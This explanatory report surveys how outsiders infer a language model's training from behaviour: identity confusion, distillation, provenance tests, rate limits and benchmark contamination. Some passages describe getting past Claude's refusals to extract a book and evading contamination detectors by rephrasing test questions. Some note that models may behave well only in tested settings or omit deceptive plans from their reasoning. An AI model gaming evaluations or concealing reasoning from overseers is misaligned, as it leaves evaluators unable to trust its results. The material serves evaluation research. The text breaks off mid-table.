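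If neither the system prompt nor post-training supplies a name, the model uses a name that is common in its other training text. If that text includes many ChatGPT conversations that people have posted, the model is likely to introduce itself as ChatGPT. The name can also depend on the language of the question. Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese. This may be because Chinese web text mentions Wenxin much more often than Gemini, but nobody outside Google can check that explanation.

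### Copying or hallucination?

Li and colleagues asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity and found that seven showed what they call identity confusion. The term covers false statements about a model's name, abilities and background, but 63% of the cases were false statements about who created the model.

They then tested whether the confused models were copies of the models they named. They gave each confused model and the model it named the same questions from a public dataset, and measured how often each used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Suppose nouns make up 25% of one model's words and 22% of the other's, and verbs make up 15% and 19%. Over these two categories, the distance between the models is the square root of 3² + 4², or 5 percentage points. Two versions of the same model should be close together, and two sizes of GPT-2 were close by this measure.

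The confused models were very different from the models they named. Li and colleagues concluded that the cause was hallucination (stating something false because it sounds plausible) rather than copying. They had to leave out one of the seven, Hailuo AI, because it had no API.

This is reasonable evidence that no company had put its own name on someone else's model. It is much weaker evidence against distillation, because a model that learned from another's answers can still write differently. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the outputs of known larger ones and found that similarity between their texts was almost useless for matching each small model to the one it learned from. Li and colleagues' own results with the measure were also unstable, since some pairs of unrelated models looked alike on some questions and quite different on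 others.

A false name can be both a hallucination and a result of distillation, because training on another model's answers is one way to make a model likely to give that name.

### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Users soon found that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. One explanation was that DeepSeek had collected ChatGPT's answers and trained on them, which OpenAI's terms forbid for competing models. The other was that DeepSeek had trained on ordinary web pages and many of them contained text from ChatGPT. We would expect the same mistake in either case, so we can't use it to determine which explanation is right.

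DeepSeek addressed the question in its paper on R1, a reasoning model built on V3. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025. According to the paper, the pretraining data for V3's base model consisted of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek wrote that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but that the company had not deliberately added such answers in the final phase of pretraining. In its published exchange with the peer reviewers, DeepSeek also denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

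DeepSeek's account makes the web explanation plausible, and in it the company admits that V3 probably did learn something from OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek is the company under suspicion, and outsiders don't have the data to check its account. The statement about web pages also covers only pretraining. V3 could have learned to call itself ChatGPT from the example answers that DeepSeek later used to turn the base model into an assistant.

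### Wrong names in 2026

Models were still giving wrong names in 2026. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 recent models with indirect questions, some of which used role play or images. One AI agent questioned each model, with up to three follow-ups if an answer was evasive, and another agent judged the answers. Most models had 120 conversations, and those that accept only text had 90.

The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0 to 82%. The highest figure was for MiniMax-M2.5, while GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B were at or near zero. Models that named another company mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The rates fell sharply between successive versions of the same model:

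| Model family | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen (3.5-Plus, then 3.6-Plus) | 74% | 14% |
| Kimi (K2.5, then K2.6) | 61% | 11% |

Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers strengthened identity training but could not confirm it. If they are right, the newer versions could have learned as much from other companies' models as the older versions did.

The researchers designed the questions to provoke mistakes, so the 82% does not estimate how often MiniMax-M2.5 gives ordinary users a wrong name. Role play also encourages a model to make things up. An agent, rather than a person, labelled the answers, and when the researchers checked a sample, they found that it had been inconsistent about which false claims were direct. They describe their results as correlational and not as firm evidence of distillation.

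*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses such mistakes as one of two measures of distillation, alongside the similarity of models' responses. Its software generates questions designed to get past identity training and builds on those that produce contradictory answers. The stricter score counts an answer only if the model claims to be another known model and the question didn't mention one. This excludes answers that merely repeat a name from the question, but the name could still have come from web text.

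### Right names

A developer can easily teach a model to state its correct name. Before Li and colleagues ran their tests, users had noticed that Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and linked to OpenAI's developer pages. Some suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and blamed training data that many companies share. By the time of the tests, Spark gave the same stock answer whenever it was asked about its identity, naming itself and iFlytek. Li and colleagues count this as a rapid improvement, and for customers it was. But the new answer is not evidence about whether Spark had been ChatGPT, because iFlytek could have added it either way.

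Tülu 3 learned to name Ai2 as its maker, but it was also trained on documented outputs from other companies' models. Ai2 used GPT-4o to write solutions to about 220,000 mathematics problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 35,000 Python programs. Together these account for more than a quarter of the prompts in the training stage that used them. If an outsider asked Tülu 3 who made it, the answer "Ai2" would not reveal that other companies' models had written part of its training data.

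A hypothetical example shows how little we learn from either answer. Suppose 30% of models distilled from ChatGPT identify themselves as ChatGPT, as do 20% of models exposed to it only through web data. Someone who initially considers the two histories equally likely should raise their estimate of distillation to 60% if a model answers "ChatGPT" and lower it to about 47% if it gives its correct name. If thorough identity training reduces both rates to zero, the answer no longer affects the estimate. Nobody has measured the real rates for commercial models.

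### Tests that don't rely on the name

Researchers have developed several tests that use the rest of a model's behaviour, and they differ in the access they need:

| Test | Question | Log-probabilities needed? | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style classifier | Which of these models wrote this text? | No | Many answers from each candidate |
| Teacher tracing | Which of these models did this one learn from? | No | Answers from each candidate teacher |
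| Two-sample test | Do two APIs serve the same model? | No | Answers from a reference model, or older answers from the same API |
| Training-order test, with queries | Does this model derive from mine? | Yes, or estimates of them | Her own training data in order; a separate reference model helps |
| Training-order test, on text alone | Does this text come from my model? | Not from the suspect model | Her own training data in order, and either a lot of text or retrained copies of her model |

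### Recognizing a model by its style

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The researchers then altered the answers in various ways and trained new classifiers on the altered texts:

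| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| Summarized by another model | 58.1% |

These patterns clearly don't depend on one telltale phrase, so a developer couldn't remove them by filtering out a rival's name.

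Student models also pick up style from their teachers. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. Since the copies started out identical, the difference must have come from the fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, and accuracy at telling these models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%.

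The classifier could be used to look for clues about where a commercial model came from. Sun and colleagues took six models, the original five and Microsoft's Phi-4, trained a classifier on five at a time, and recorded how it labelled the sixth model's answers. The classifiers attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, but 76.0% of DeepSeek-V3's answers to Phi-4, even though DeepSeek-V3 had called itself ChatGPT.

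These labels are not evidence that one model was derived from another, because the classifier has to choose one of the five models even if none of them is related to the sixth. The labels also can't show which model learned from the other. When ChatGPT was the sixth model, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, although Phi-4 is newer and its developers relied heavily on synthetic data.

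### Tracing a student to its teacher

The classifier behind the 98.9% result was trained on the students' own answers, so the result doesn't mean that an outsider can identify a model's teacher. An outsider would have to learn each candidate teacher's habits and look for them in the student's answers, which is much harder.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether a student model's outputs reveal which teacher model it was trained on. Their students were copies of GPT-2, a small, old model, trained on the outputs of five open models for tasks such as summarizing news and answering questions. Comparing word use or meaning across whole texts identified the teacher little better than chance. Measuring how predictable the student's text was under each teacher, which requires the teachers' log-probabilities, did not reliably identify the right one either.

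Sentence structure worked better. The researchers labelled each word with its part of speech, so that "the old cat slept" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They took the 50 most common sequences of four labels in the teachers' outputs and trained a simple classifier to identify each teacher by the sequences it used. On the students' outputs, the classifier identified the right teacher between 51% and 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. For three of the seven tasks, the figures in the paper's text differ somewhat from those in its results table, but all are well above chance.

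This is far from enough to accuse a company. The experiment was also easier than a real case, because each student had only one teacher, which was always on the list of candidates. A commercial model may have learned from several other models and from people, and its developer may have trained it further afterwards. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say the practical value of their accuracy is unclear.

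### Checking whether two APIs serve the same model

Some suspicions are simpler. Users who thought Spark was ChatGPT under another name weren't asking about its training data, only whether two services were running the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for questions of this kind:

1. Send the same prompts to both APIs several times and collect the answers.
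2. Count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, or the same character if the models split text differently.
3. Average these counts for pairs of answers from the first API, pairs from the second, and mixed pairs.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.

If the APIs serve the same model, mixed pairs, with one answer from each API, should match at about as many positions as the other pairs, and the result should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the first API match at 30 positions on average, two from the second at 32, and mixed pairs at 24. The result is 30 + 32 − (2 × 24), or 14. To check whether 14 could be chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the result is at least as large.

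In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It caught nearly every case in which one model replaced another, except for some closely related Llama models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

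A match on this test would have strongly supported the suspicion about Spark. A difference would have been weaker evidence against it, because even light fine-tuning or, presumably, a new system prompt can produce one. The size of the difference also doesn't show whether one model was derived from another. The Llama-3 8B that the company Perplexity served differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

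### Traces of the training order

Similarity tests have a more basic problem. Models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own fine-tuned descendant, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They looked for evidence that similar data can't explain, and found it in the order of the training examples.

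Developers usually shuffle their data before training. A model memorises examples from late in training slightly better than early ones, and a fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern. Suppose Alice trained a model and suspects that Bob's product is a fine-tuned copy. She measures the probability Bob's model assigns to each of her training examples, then checks whether the later ones tend to score higher. If Bob trained his model independently, even on the same documents, the examples that came late in her random order should not tend to score higher. Alice can therefore calculate the chance of a false accusation, which the membership tests for single books did not allow.

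The researchers tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, a correlation that strong would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million times. A Pythia model trained on almost the same data in a different order showed practically no correlation.

With a closed product, Alice would have to estimate the probabilities from Bob's text, which takes the number of samples described earlier. Kuditipudi and colleagues also offer two tests for when she has only text that Bob has published. One measures overlaps between his text and different parts of her training data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. The other needs only a few hundred, but she must first retrain several copies of her model on the last part of her data, for example the final 1%, each in a new random order. She then checks whether the original model assigns Bob's text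 a higher probability than the copies do.

These tests can only be run by someone who has the training data in its original order. Anyone can get this for Pythia and OLMo, but only OpenAI has it for GPT-6 Astra. The main experiments also used fine-tuned copies, which start from the original weights. A model trained only on another model's answers, as in the accusation against DeepSeek, would presumably carry a much fainter trace of that model's training order, if any.

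## Whom do rate limits and account controls hold back?

Rate limits barely slow someone who wants to recover one book, but they can delay statistical methods by days or weeks. A company can get around the limits by spreading its queries over thousands of accounts, but most researchers can't, because they work from one account in their own name.

### Current limits

Providers limit requests per minute, tokens per minute and spending per month. A customer has to stop or wait on reaching any one of these. OpenAI lists the following standard limits for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's page on rate limits gives those for Claude Opus 5.5:

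| Tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Spending per month |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| OpenAI Build | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| OpenAI Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |
| Anthropic Start | 4,000 | 2 million in, 400,000 out | $500 |
| Anthropic Build | 10,000 | 5 million in, 1 million out | $1,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | 13,000 | 10 million in, 2 million out | $200,000 |

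OpenAI moves customers up to its Launch tier once they have bought $100 of credit in total, and to its Grow tier at $500, so anyone who can pay for a large experiment soon qualifies for the highest limits. Anthropic promotes customers based on their usage history and standing, and may start new ones on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud.

Google shows customers their request limits only inside AI Studio, its website for developers, but it publishes its spending limits. These are $10 in any ten minutes for the lowest paid tier and $200 for the two tiers above it.

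OpenAI and Anthropic set limits per organization, and Google sets them per project, so colleagues in one laboratory may have to share an allowance.

### How long different inferences take

The shortest possible time for each method is its number of requests divided by the rate limit. The table uses a limit of 10,000 requests a minute, which both companies allow in their middle tiers, and a hypothetical limit of 500.

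| Inference | Requests | Time at 500 a minute | Time at 10,000 a minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recovering the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 738 | 1.5 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Testing GPT-4 for missing names in 571 books | 57,100 | 1.9 hours | 6 minutes |
| Recovering a private key from a simulated filter | about 340,000 | 11 hours | 34 minutes |
| Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo | up to 40 million | 56 days | 2.8 days |
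| Estimating a one-in-a-million token probability to within 10% | about 100 million | 139 days | 7 days |
| Recovering GPT-2's whole vocabulary | 820 million | 3.1 years | 57 days |

According to Ahmed and colleagues, the 738 requests for the book were 258 attempts to get past the model's refusal and 480 requests to continue. A limit of 10,000 requests a minute would allow that many in about four seconds, but extraction takes longer because each continuation has to wait for the one before. If each continuation took ten seconds, the whole book would take about 80 minutes, and the rate limit would make no difference. Even with GPT-4.1, which took 5,179 attempts before it began reproducing the same book, the limit would have delayed the researchers by only about half a minute.

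The last row comes from an experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues. A developer builds a model's vocabulary from strings that are common in a body of text, so the vocabulary gives clues to what that text contained. GPT-2's includes "TheNitromeFan", the name of a Reddit user. To test whether a string was a single token, the researchers sent GPT-2 the sentence "My favorite color is red", then many copies of the string, then "My favorite color is". GPT-2 can process only a fixed number of tokens at once. If the string is one token, the copies fit and GPT-2 can still use the word "red" to complete the last sentence. If it is two tokens, the copies take up twice as much room and "red" no longer fits. Recovering the whole vocabulary this way took 820 million queries, but working out how GPT-2 splits a particular text took only about 30,000 per megabyte.

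Price can be a bigger obstacle than the rate limit. Suppose a tester wants to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million token after a 100-token passage. Drawing 100 million one-token samples at GPT-6 Astra's list prices would cost about $105,000, even if the model answered without any reasoning. Few researchers would pay that to estimate one token's probability, whatever the rate limit.

Statistical tests have a practical advantage over extraction because their prompts usually don't depend on earlier answers, so a tester can prepare them all in advance and submit them as a batch for the provider to process later. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in a batch, more than enough for the missing-name test on all 571 books.

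### Limits on answer length

Limiting the length of each answer does little to prevent extraction and can even make it easier. When Ahmed and colleagues allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 1,000 tokens per answer, it sometimes refused to continue. After they reduced the maximum to 250 tokens, it no longer refused.

Shorter answers make extraction more expensive, because each request normally includes all the text so far. Halving the answer length would double the number of requests and roughly double the $120 bill for the Harry Potter book. But the repeated text needn't use up much of Anthropic's token limit, because the company doesn't count input toward the limit if its system has stored it from an earlier request.

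### Identity checks and hidden reasoning

In 2025, OpenAI began asking some customers to prove their identity. Singh (2025) reported that an organization would need a government-issued ID to use certain advanced models, that one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, and that some organizations would not qualify. This requirement is a much bigger obstacle to someone who wants 20,000 accounts than to someone who wants one. It still takes away a researcher's anonymity and excludes people whose ID comes from a country OpenAI doesn't support. According to OpenAI's current help page on verification, some models and features also require a separate review.

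Verification has also affected how much of a model's reasoning customers can see. For reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave customers at most a summary of the reasoning. According to one user in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's developer forum, unverified customers in the higher tiers could use these two models but didn't get the summaries, and those in the lower tiers couldn't use the models at all.

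Hiding the raw reasoning makes distillation harder, because a rival's model could otherwise learn from the steps as well as the answers. It also removes possible clues to what the developer rewarded during post-training.

### Anthropic's account of distillation in 2026

Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. Of the more than 16 million exchanges, it attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

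The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account. Under Anthropic's current request limits, one Start-tier customer could send 670 requests in ten seconds and all 16 million in under three days. So the request limit can't be the main reason for using so many accounts, although token and spending limits would have slowed a single account much more.

Access and concealment are better explanations. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services, which resell it through networks of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that this happened within hours. Anthropic also saw accounts that shared payment methods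 and coordinated their timing, and took this as a sign that DeepSeek was spreading its traffic to get more answers and avoid detection.

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Anthropic says Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Text produced this way may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer, so it is poor evidence of how Claude works, but another model can still learn from it.

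All these figures are Anthropic's own. The company says it identified those responsible from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies, but it published none of the underlying data. It also uses the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) and Just Security both take the 16 million figure from Anthropic. Just Security, whose article argues for sanctions, adds that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, and that Google had reported similar attempts on Gemini. This makes Anthropic's general account more believable, but it doesn't confirm the counts. DeepSeek's denial to the reviewers at *Nature* concerned R1 and OpenAI's models, so it doesn't settle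 the matter either.

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release. If this account is right, a provider can get much better evidence of distillation than an outsider who studies the finished model. But a provider can tell from its logs only which answers someone collected, not how much of that material went into a particular model or how much the model improved as a result.

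### Countermeasures that can catch researchers

Anthropic has built classifiers to detect signs of distillation, including prompts meant to draw out Claude's reasoning, and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It shares technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models, without making them worse for customers.

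Some research resembles the traffic these tools are meant to catch. Anthropic lists three signs of distillation: a huge volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that would be valuable for training a model. The missing-name test consists of 57,100 nearly identical prompts, so it is clearly repetitive and arguably high-volume in a narrow area. A good classifier might still allow it, because one-word answers about characters in novels are of little use for training, but outsiders don't know exactly what Anthropic blocks.

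A ban also harms a researcher more than a proxy service. The service expects to lose accounts and has others ready, but a researcher who opened a second account under another name would be doing what Anthropic calls fraud. She also has to describe her methods when she publishes, so the company will learn what she did.

Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because people most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. This seems a reasonable response to abuse, but it makes access harder for some of the people most likely to study the model honestly.

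### Pooled accounts and other people's queries

A limit on each account doesn't work against someone who has several accounts. Carlini and colleagues considered defending against their attack on model width by capping the number of queries with logit bias for any one prompt. Their formula gives a cap of 819 queries to hide widths up to 4,096. An attacker who needs 4,100 logits and learns four from each query has to send 1,025 queries. If she sends half of them from a second account, neither account reaches the cap.

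To stop her, the provider has to count queries from all its customers together. This is the standard defence against a Sybil attack, in which one attacker uses many false identities. Carlini and colleagues warn that combining customers' queries creates a privacy risk, which Debenedetti and colleagues had demonstrated the year before.

The researchers attacked a published defence for image classifiers. It protects against people who submit many slightly altered versions of an image to find one that the classifier gets wrong. The defence stores a fingerprint of every image that any user submits, and rejects new images that closely resemble earlier ones. Anyone can therefore submit an image and learn from a rejection that someone has probably submitted it before. The researchers simulated a service to which users had sent 1,000 images, then submitted those images and 1,000 others. From the rejections,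 they correctly determined which of the 2,000 images users had sent.

A journalist who suspected that a company was asking a language model about a particular merger could submit the likely question and see whether the system blocked it. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that a defence against model copying would have the same weakness if it pooled queries. They didn't test such a defence, and at the time they knew of no published method that pooled queries.

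The risk from Anthropic's system is probably much smaller. The company describes looking for tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of accounts, so one matching question should have no visible effect, but outsiders can't check this because the company hasn't published the design. A provider could avoid the risk altogether by examining each account separately, but it would then miss pooled accounts.

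### Permission and safe harbour

Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission for their attack, so the company could decide which of its models they tested and ask them to withhold some of the results.

Researchers who don't ask permission have to consider the provider's terms. OpenAI's 2023 terms banned automated data extraction, and read literally, that ban could cover a membership test that collects thousands of answers with a script.

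In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that fear of suspension or legal action discourages good-faith research. They propose that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow accepted rules for reporting flaws. They also want developers to protect these researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for them. They consider company-run access programmes a poor substitute, partly because these aren't independent of the companies' interests.

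Anthropic's report strengthens the case for independent vouching. If fraudsters pose as researchers, providers will check researchers more strictly. A university could confirm a researcher's identity without giving the provider a say over what she studies. She would still have to pay for her queries and work with whatever the API returns, but she could run 57,100 similar prompts with less fear of losing her account.

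## What can evaluators conclude from behaviour when they do not know the training?

Evaluators can usually conclude more from a failure than from a good result. If a model gives dangerous instructions during a test, the deployed system can do so too, however it was trained. If it refuses every request or answers every question correctly, the developer may have trained it on that test, and outsiders have no reliable way to rule this out.

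### What an evaluator may not know

Contamination can inflate a model's score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. An evaluator can look for signs of it, such as the model reciting a question's wording or doing much better on old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty.

Safety tests often put a model in an invented situation, such as an office where it could finish its work faster by reading private email. A model that was trained in similar situations and rewarded for good conduct may behave well there and badly elsewhere. The evaluator can change the setting step by step and see whether the good conduct persists. If it disappears, narrow training is one explanation, but the new setting may also have confused the model.

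Evaluators also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, looking for plans to deceive. If the developer penalized such reasoning during training, the model may have learned to leave it out without changing its behaviour. An evaluator can catch some omissions by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the answer but never appears in the reasoning, the reasoning is incomplete. This test doesn't show whether the developer penalized anything, and it requires the full reasoning, which customers of closed models often can't see.

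An evaluator may also not know whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a filter. An error code such as Gemini's RECITATION shows that a filter was responsible, but a filter that returns an ordinary-looking refusal is hard to spot. The difference matters if the evaluator wants to know what the model would do if someone bypassed the filter.

Of these unknowns, researchers have studied contamination most closely, often by contaminating models on purpose.

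### Close copies in open training data

A close copy of a test question needn't share any of its wording. "Ana had 12 pencils and gave away 5; how many are left?" teaches the same thing as a subtraction question about Tom's apples. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2. They searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, 260 gigabytes in total. For each test question, they used software to find the training texts closest in meaning, then used another language model to judge whether solving each one would be enough to solve the question.

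The researchers found at least one close copy for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every question in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. The true CodeForces figure could be higher, because the judge model missed some copies and the search covered little of the pretraining data. But with 100 or more candidates per question, the judge had many chances to accept a wrong match, so the researchers had a second model recheck the matches it accepted.

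Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, mostly by searching for matching strings. When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published methods, none removed more than 6.5% of the close copies. Even exact copies can remain. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo's reinforcement learning data, an error Ai2 has since fixed.

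The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. Accuracy stayed flat on a related benchmark, but this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance there. An evaluator who compared the two halves of MuSR to look for contamination would have found no sign of it.

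Close copies made up about four in 10,000 items in the real data. When the researchers mixed in artificial copies of MuSR questions at that rate, three models' scores on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. This shows that a realistic amount of contamination can matter, but not how inflated any published MuSR score is, because their search found no copies of MuSR questions in Olmo's data.

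### Rephrased questions that detectors miss

A developer who wanted to cheat could train a model on rephrased test questions. Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, tried this with Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft. They had GPT-4 rephrase half the questions from each of four benchmarks, then mixed the rephrased questions into ordinary fine-tuning data. For comparison, they trained other copies of Phi-2 on the original wording.

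The table gives averages over the four benchmarks. The last column shows the share of trained-on questions that the best of five detectors caught while wrongly flagging 1% of the other questions. A detector that guessed at random would score about 1%.

| Questions in the fine-tuning data | Gain on those questions (points) | Gain on the other half (points) | Caught by the best detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
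| Original wording, once | 22 | 8 | 6.7% |
| Original wording, five times | 43 | 11 | 21.2% |
| Rephrased, once | 10 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Rephrased, five times | 15 | 6 | 1.6% |

Rephrasing removed more than half of the cheater's gain but made detection practically impossible. Four of the five detectors also needed the model's probabilities. The fifth used only the model's text and detected 5.6% of the questions, even after five repetitions of the original wording.

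A dishonest developer could train on rewritten test questions, hand over its training data, and still pass a check in which a language model compares the training texts with the test questions. Such a checker recognized over 97% of rephrased questions. Dekoninck and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite the questions more drastically and dropped any that the checker still recognized. Training on the remaining questions raised scores by 4 to 8 points.

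They think most developers are negligent rather than dishonest. Their results still undermine the common precaution of reporting a separate score for the questions that don't appear in the training data, because those scores also rose in this experiment.

### Does reinforcement learning hide contamination?

In experiments on small models, later reinforcement learning hid much of the evidence of training on benchmark questions, while most of the inflated score remained. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. This raised its average score by 8.8 points compared with fine-tuning without benchmark questions. They then applied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several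 answers to each question and learns from those that score above the group's average. The GRPO questions did not come from the benchmarks.

Before GRPO, a simple detector based on the probabilities of the model's own answers had an AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. GRPO lowered this to 0.61, and a longer GRPO run brought it close to 0.5. The strongest detector's AUC fell only from 0.89 to 0.80, but using that detector assumes the evaluator knows what kind of data the developer used. The two detectors that need only text scored 0.53 and 0.56 before GRPO, so users of a text-only interface had little evidence even then.

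Having seen the questions in training still raised the model's score. Wang and colleagues report that 7.1 points of inflation remained, but they compare a model that had GRPO with one that didn't. Their figures give a gap of 5.0 points when the comparison is with a clean model that had the same GRPO training.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning makes the model more confident in its correct answers, especially on unseen questions, where it had been less confident. This narrows the gap between seen and unseen questions that detectors measure. The cause seems to be clipping, a standard feature that limits how much any one answer can change the model in an update. Without clipping, the simple detector's AUC fell by only 0.02 instead of 0.14. Since many reinforcement learning methods use clipping, developers may be hiding contamination without meaning to.

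Contamination was even harder to detect when it came at the end of training. Wang and colleagues took four reasoning models that were already trained and fine-tuned them on test questions with worked reasoning. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, yet most detectors stayed near chance. The models had also become more confident on the half of each benchmark they had not seen.

A developer can also use test questions in reinforcement learning. This rewards correct answers instead of making a given text more likely, so it doesn't leave the trace that most detectors look for. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, propose asking the model for a solution and then for a different one. A model that trained on the question tends to repeat the same reasoning. They measure this using the model's uncertainty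 at each token, and report AUC gains of up to 30% over earlier methods. The calculation needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which commercial APIs don't return. In Wang and colleagues' short runs, adding test questions to the reinforcement learning made no significant difference to scores, so undetected contamination of this kind may do less harm.

### What a clean audit rules out

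A contamination test that finds nothing may have been too weak to find anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how weak. Suppose an auditor tests m questions with a detector, and e is the average difference in its scores between seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. The smallest share of contaminated questions that she has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is roughly:

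smallest detectable share = 2.486 / (e × √m)

With 1,000 questions and an e of 0.5, this is 16%. If concealment reduces e to 0.1, it is 79%, so the audit would probably not detect that the developer had used half the benchmark. The formula is only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose how many questions to test, the number was wrong in all nine of their trials. An auditor of a closed model also can't measure e, because she doesn't know which questions the model has seen, but she can calculate what her result would mean for several plausible values of e.

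Audits produce both false positives and false negatives. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), just over 60% of the outcomes were correct. Some methods wrongly flagged a difference between real and machine-written text as a sign of training, and one missed nearly all the data the models had trained on. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites tests on models that researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions once or twice. Every method performed within a few points of chance, including one that uses the model's internal activity, so even full access to the weights might not solve the problem.

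An evaluator who has only a model's text can look for answers that arrive suspiciously fast. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) examined 45 attempts at programming problems. In 15 of them, the model gave a solution without reasoning and took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 18.5 seconds for the rest. That fits recall, but the sample is tiny, and the researchers seem to have identified contamination from the model's behaviour rather than from training records.

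### How far should a test result change an evaluator's mind?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer trained on her benchmark. Her detector flags 60% of the benchmarks that developers trained on and 5% of the others.

Out of 1,000 such cases, the model would have been trained on the benchmark in 300, and the detector would flag 180 of those and miss 120. It would flag 35 of the other 700 and leave 665 unflagged. If the detector doesn't flag the benchmark, the probability that the model was trained on it is therefore 120 out of 785, or 15%. If it does, the probability is 180 out of 215, or 84%.

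Now suppose the developer has hidden the contamination, for example by rephrasing, and the detector catches only 10% of cases, with the same false positive rate as before. The table compares this detector with a search for long verbatim extracts, which also succeeds in 10% of cases but gives a false positive only once in 10,000.

| Test | True positives | False positives | Probability after a positive | Probability after a negative |
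|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
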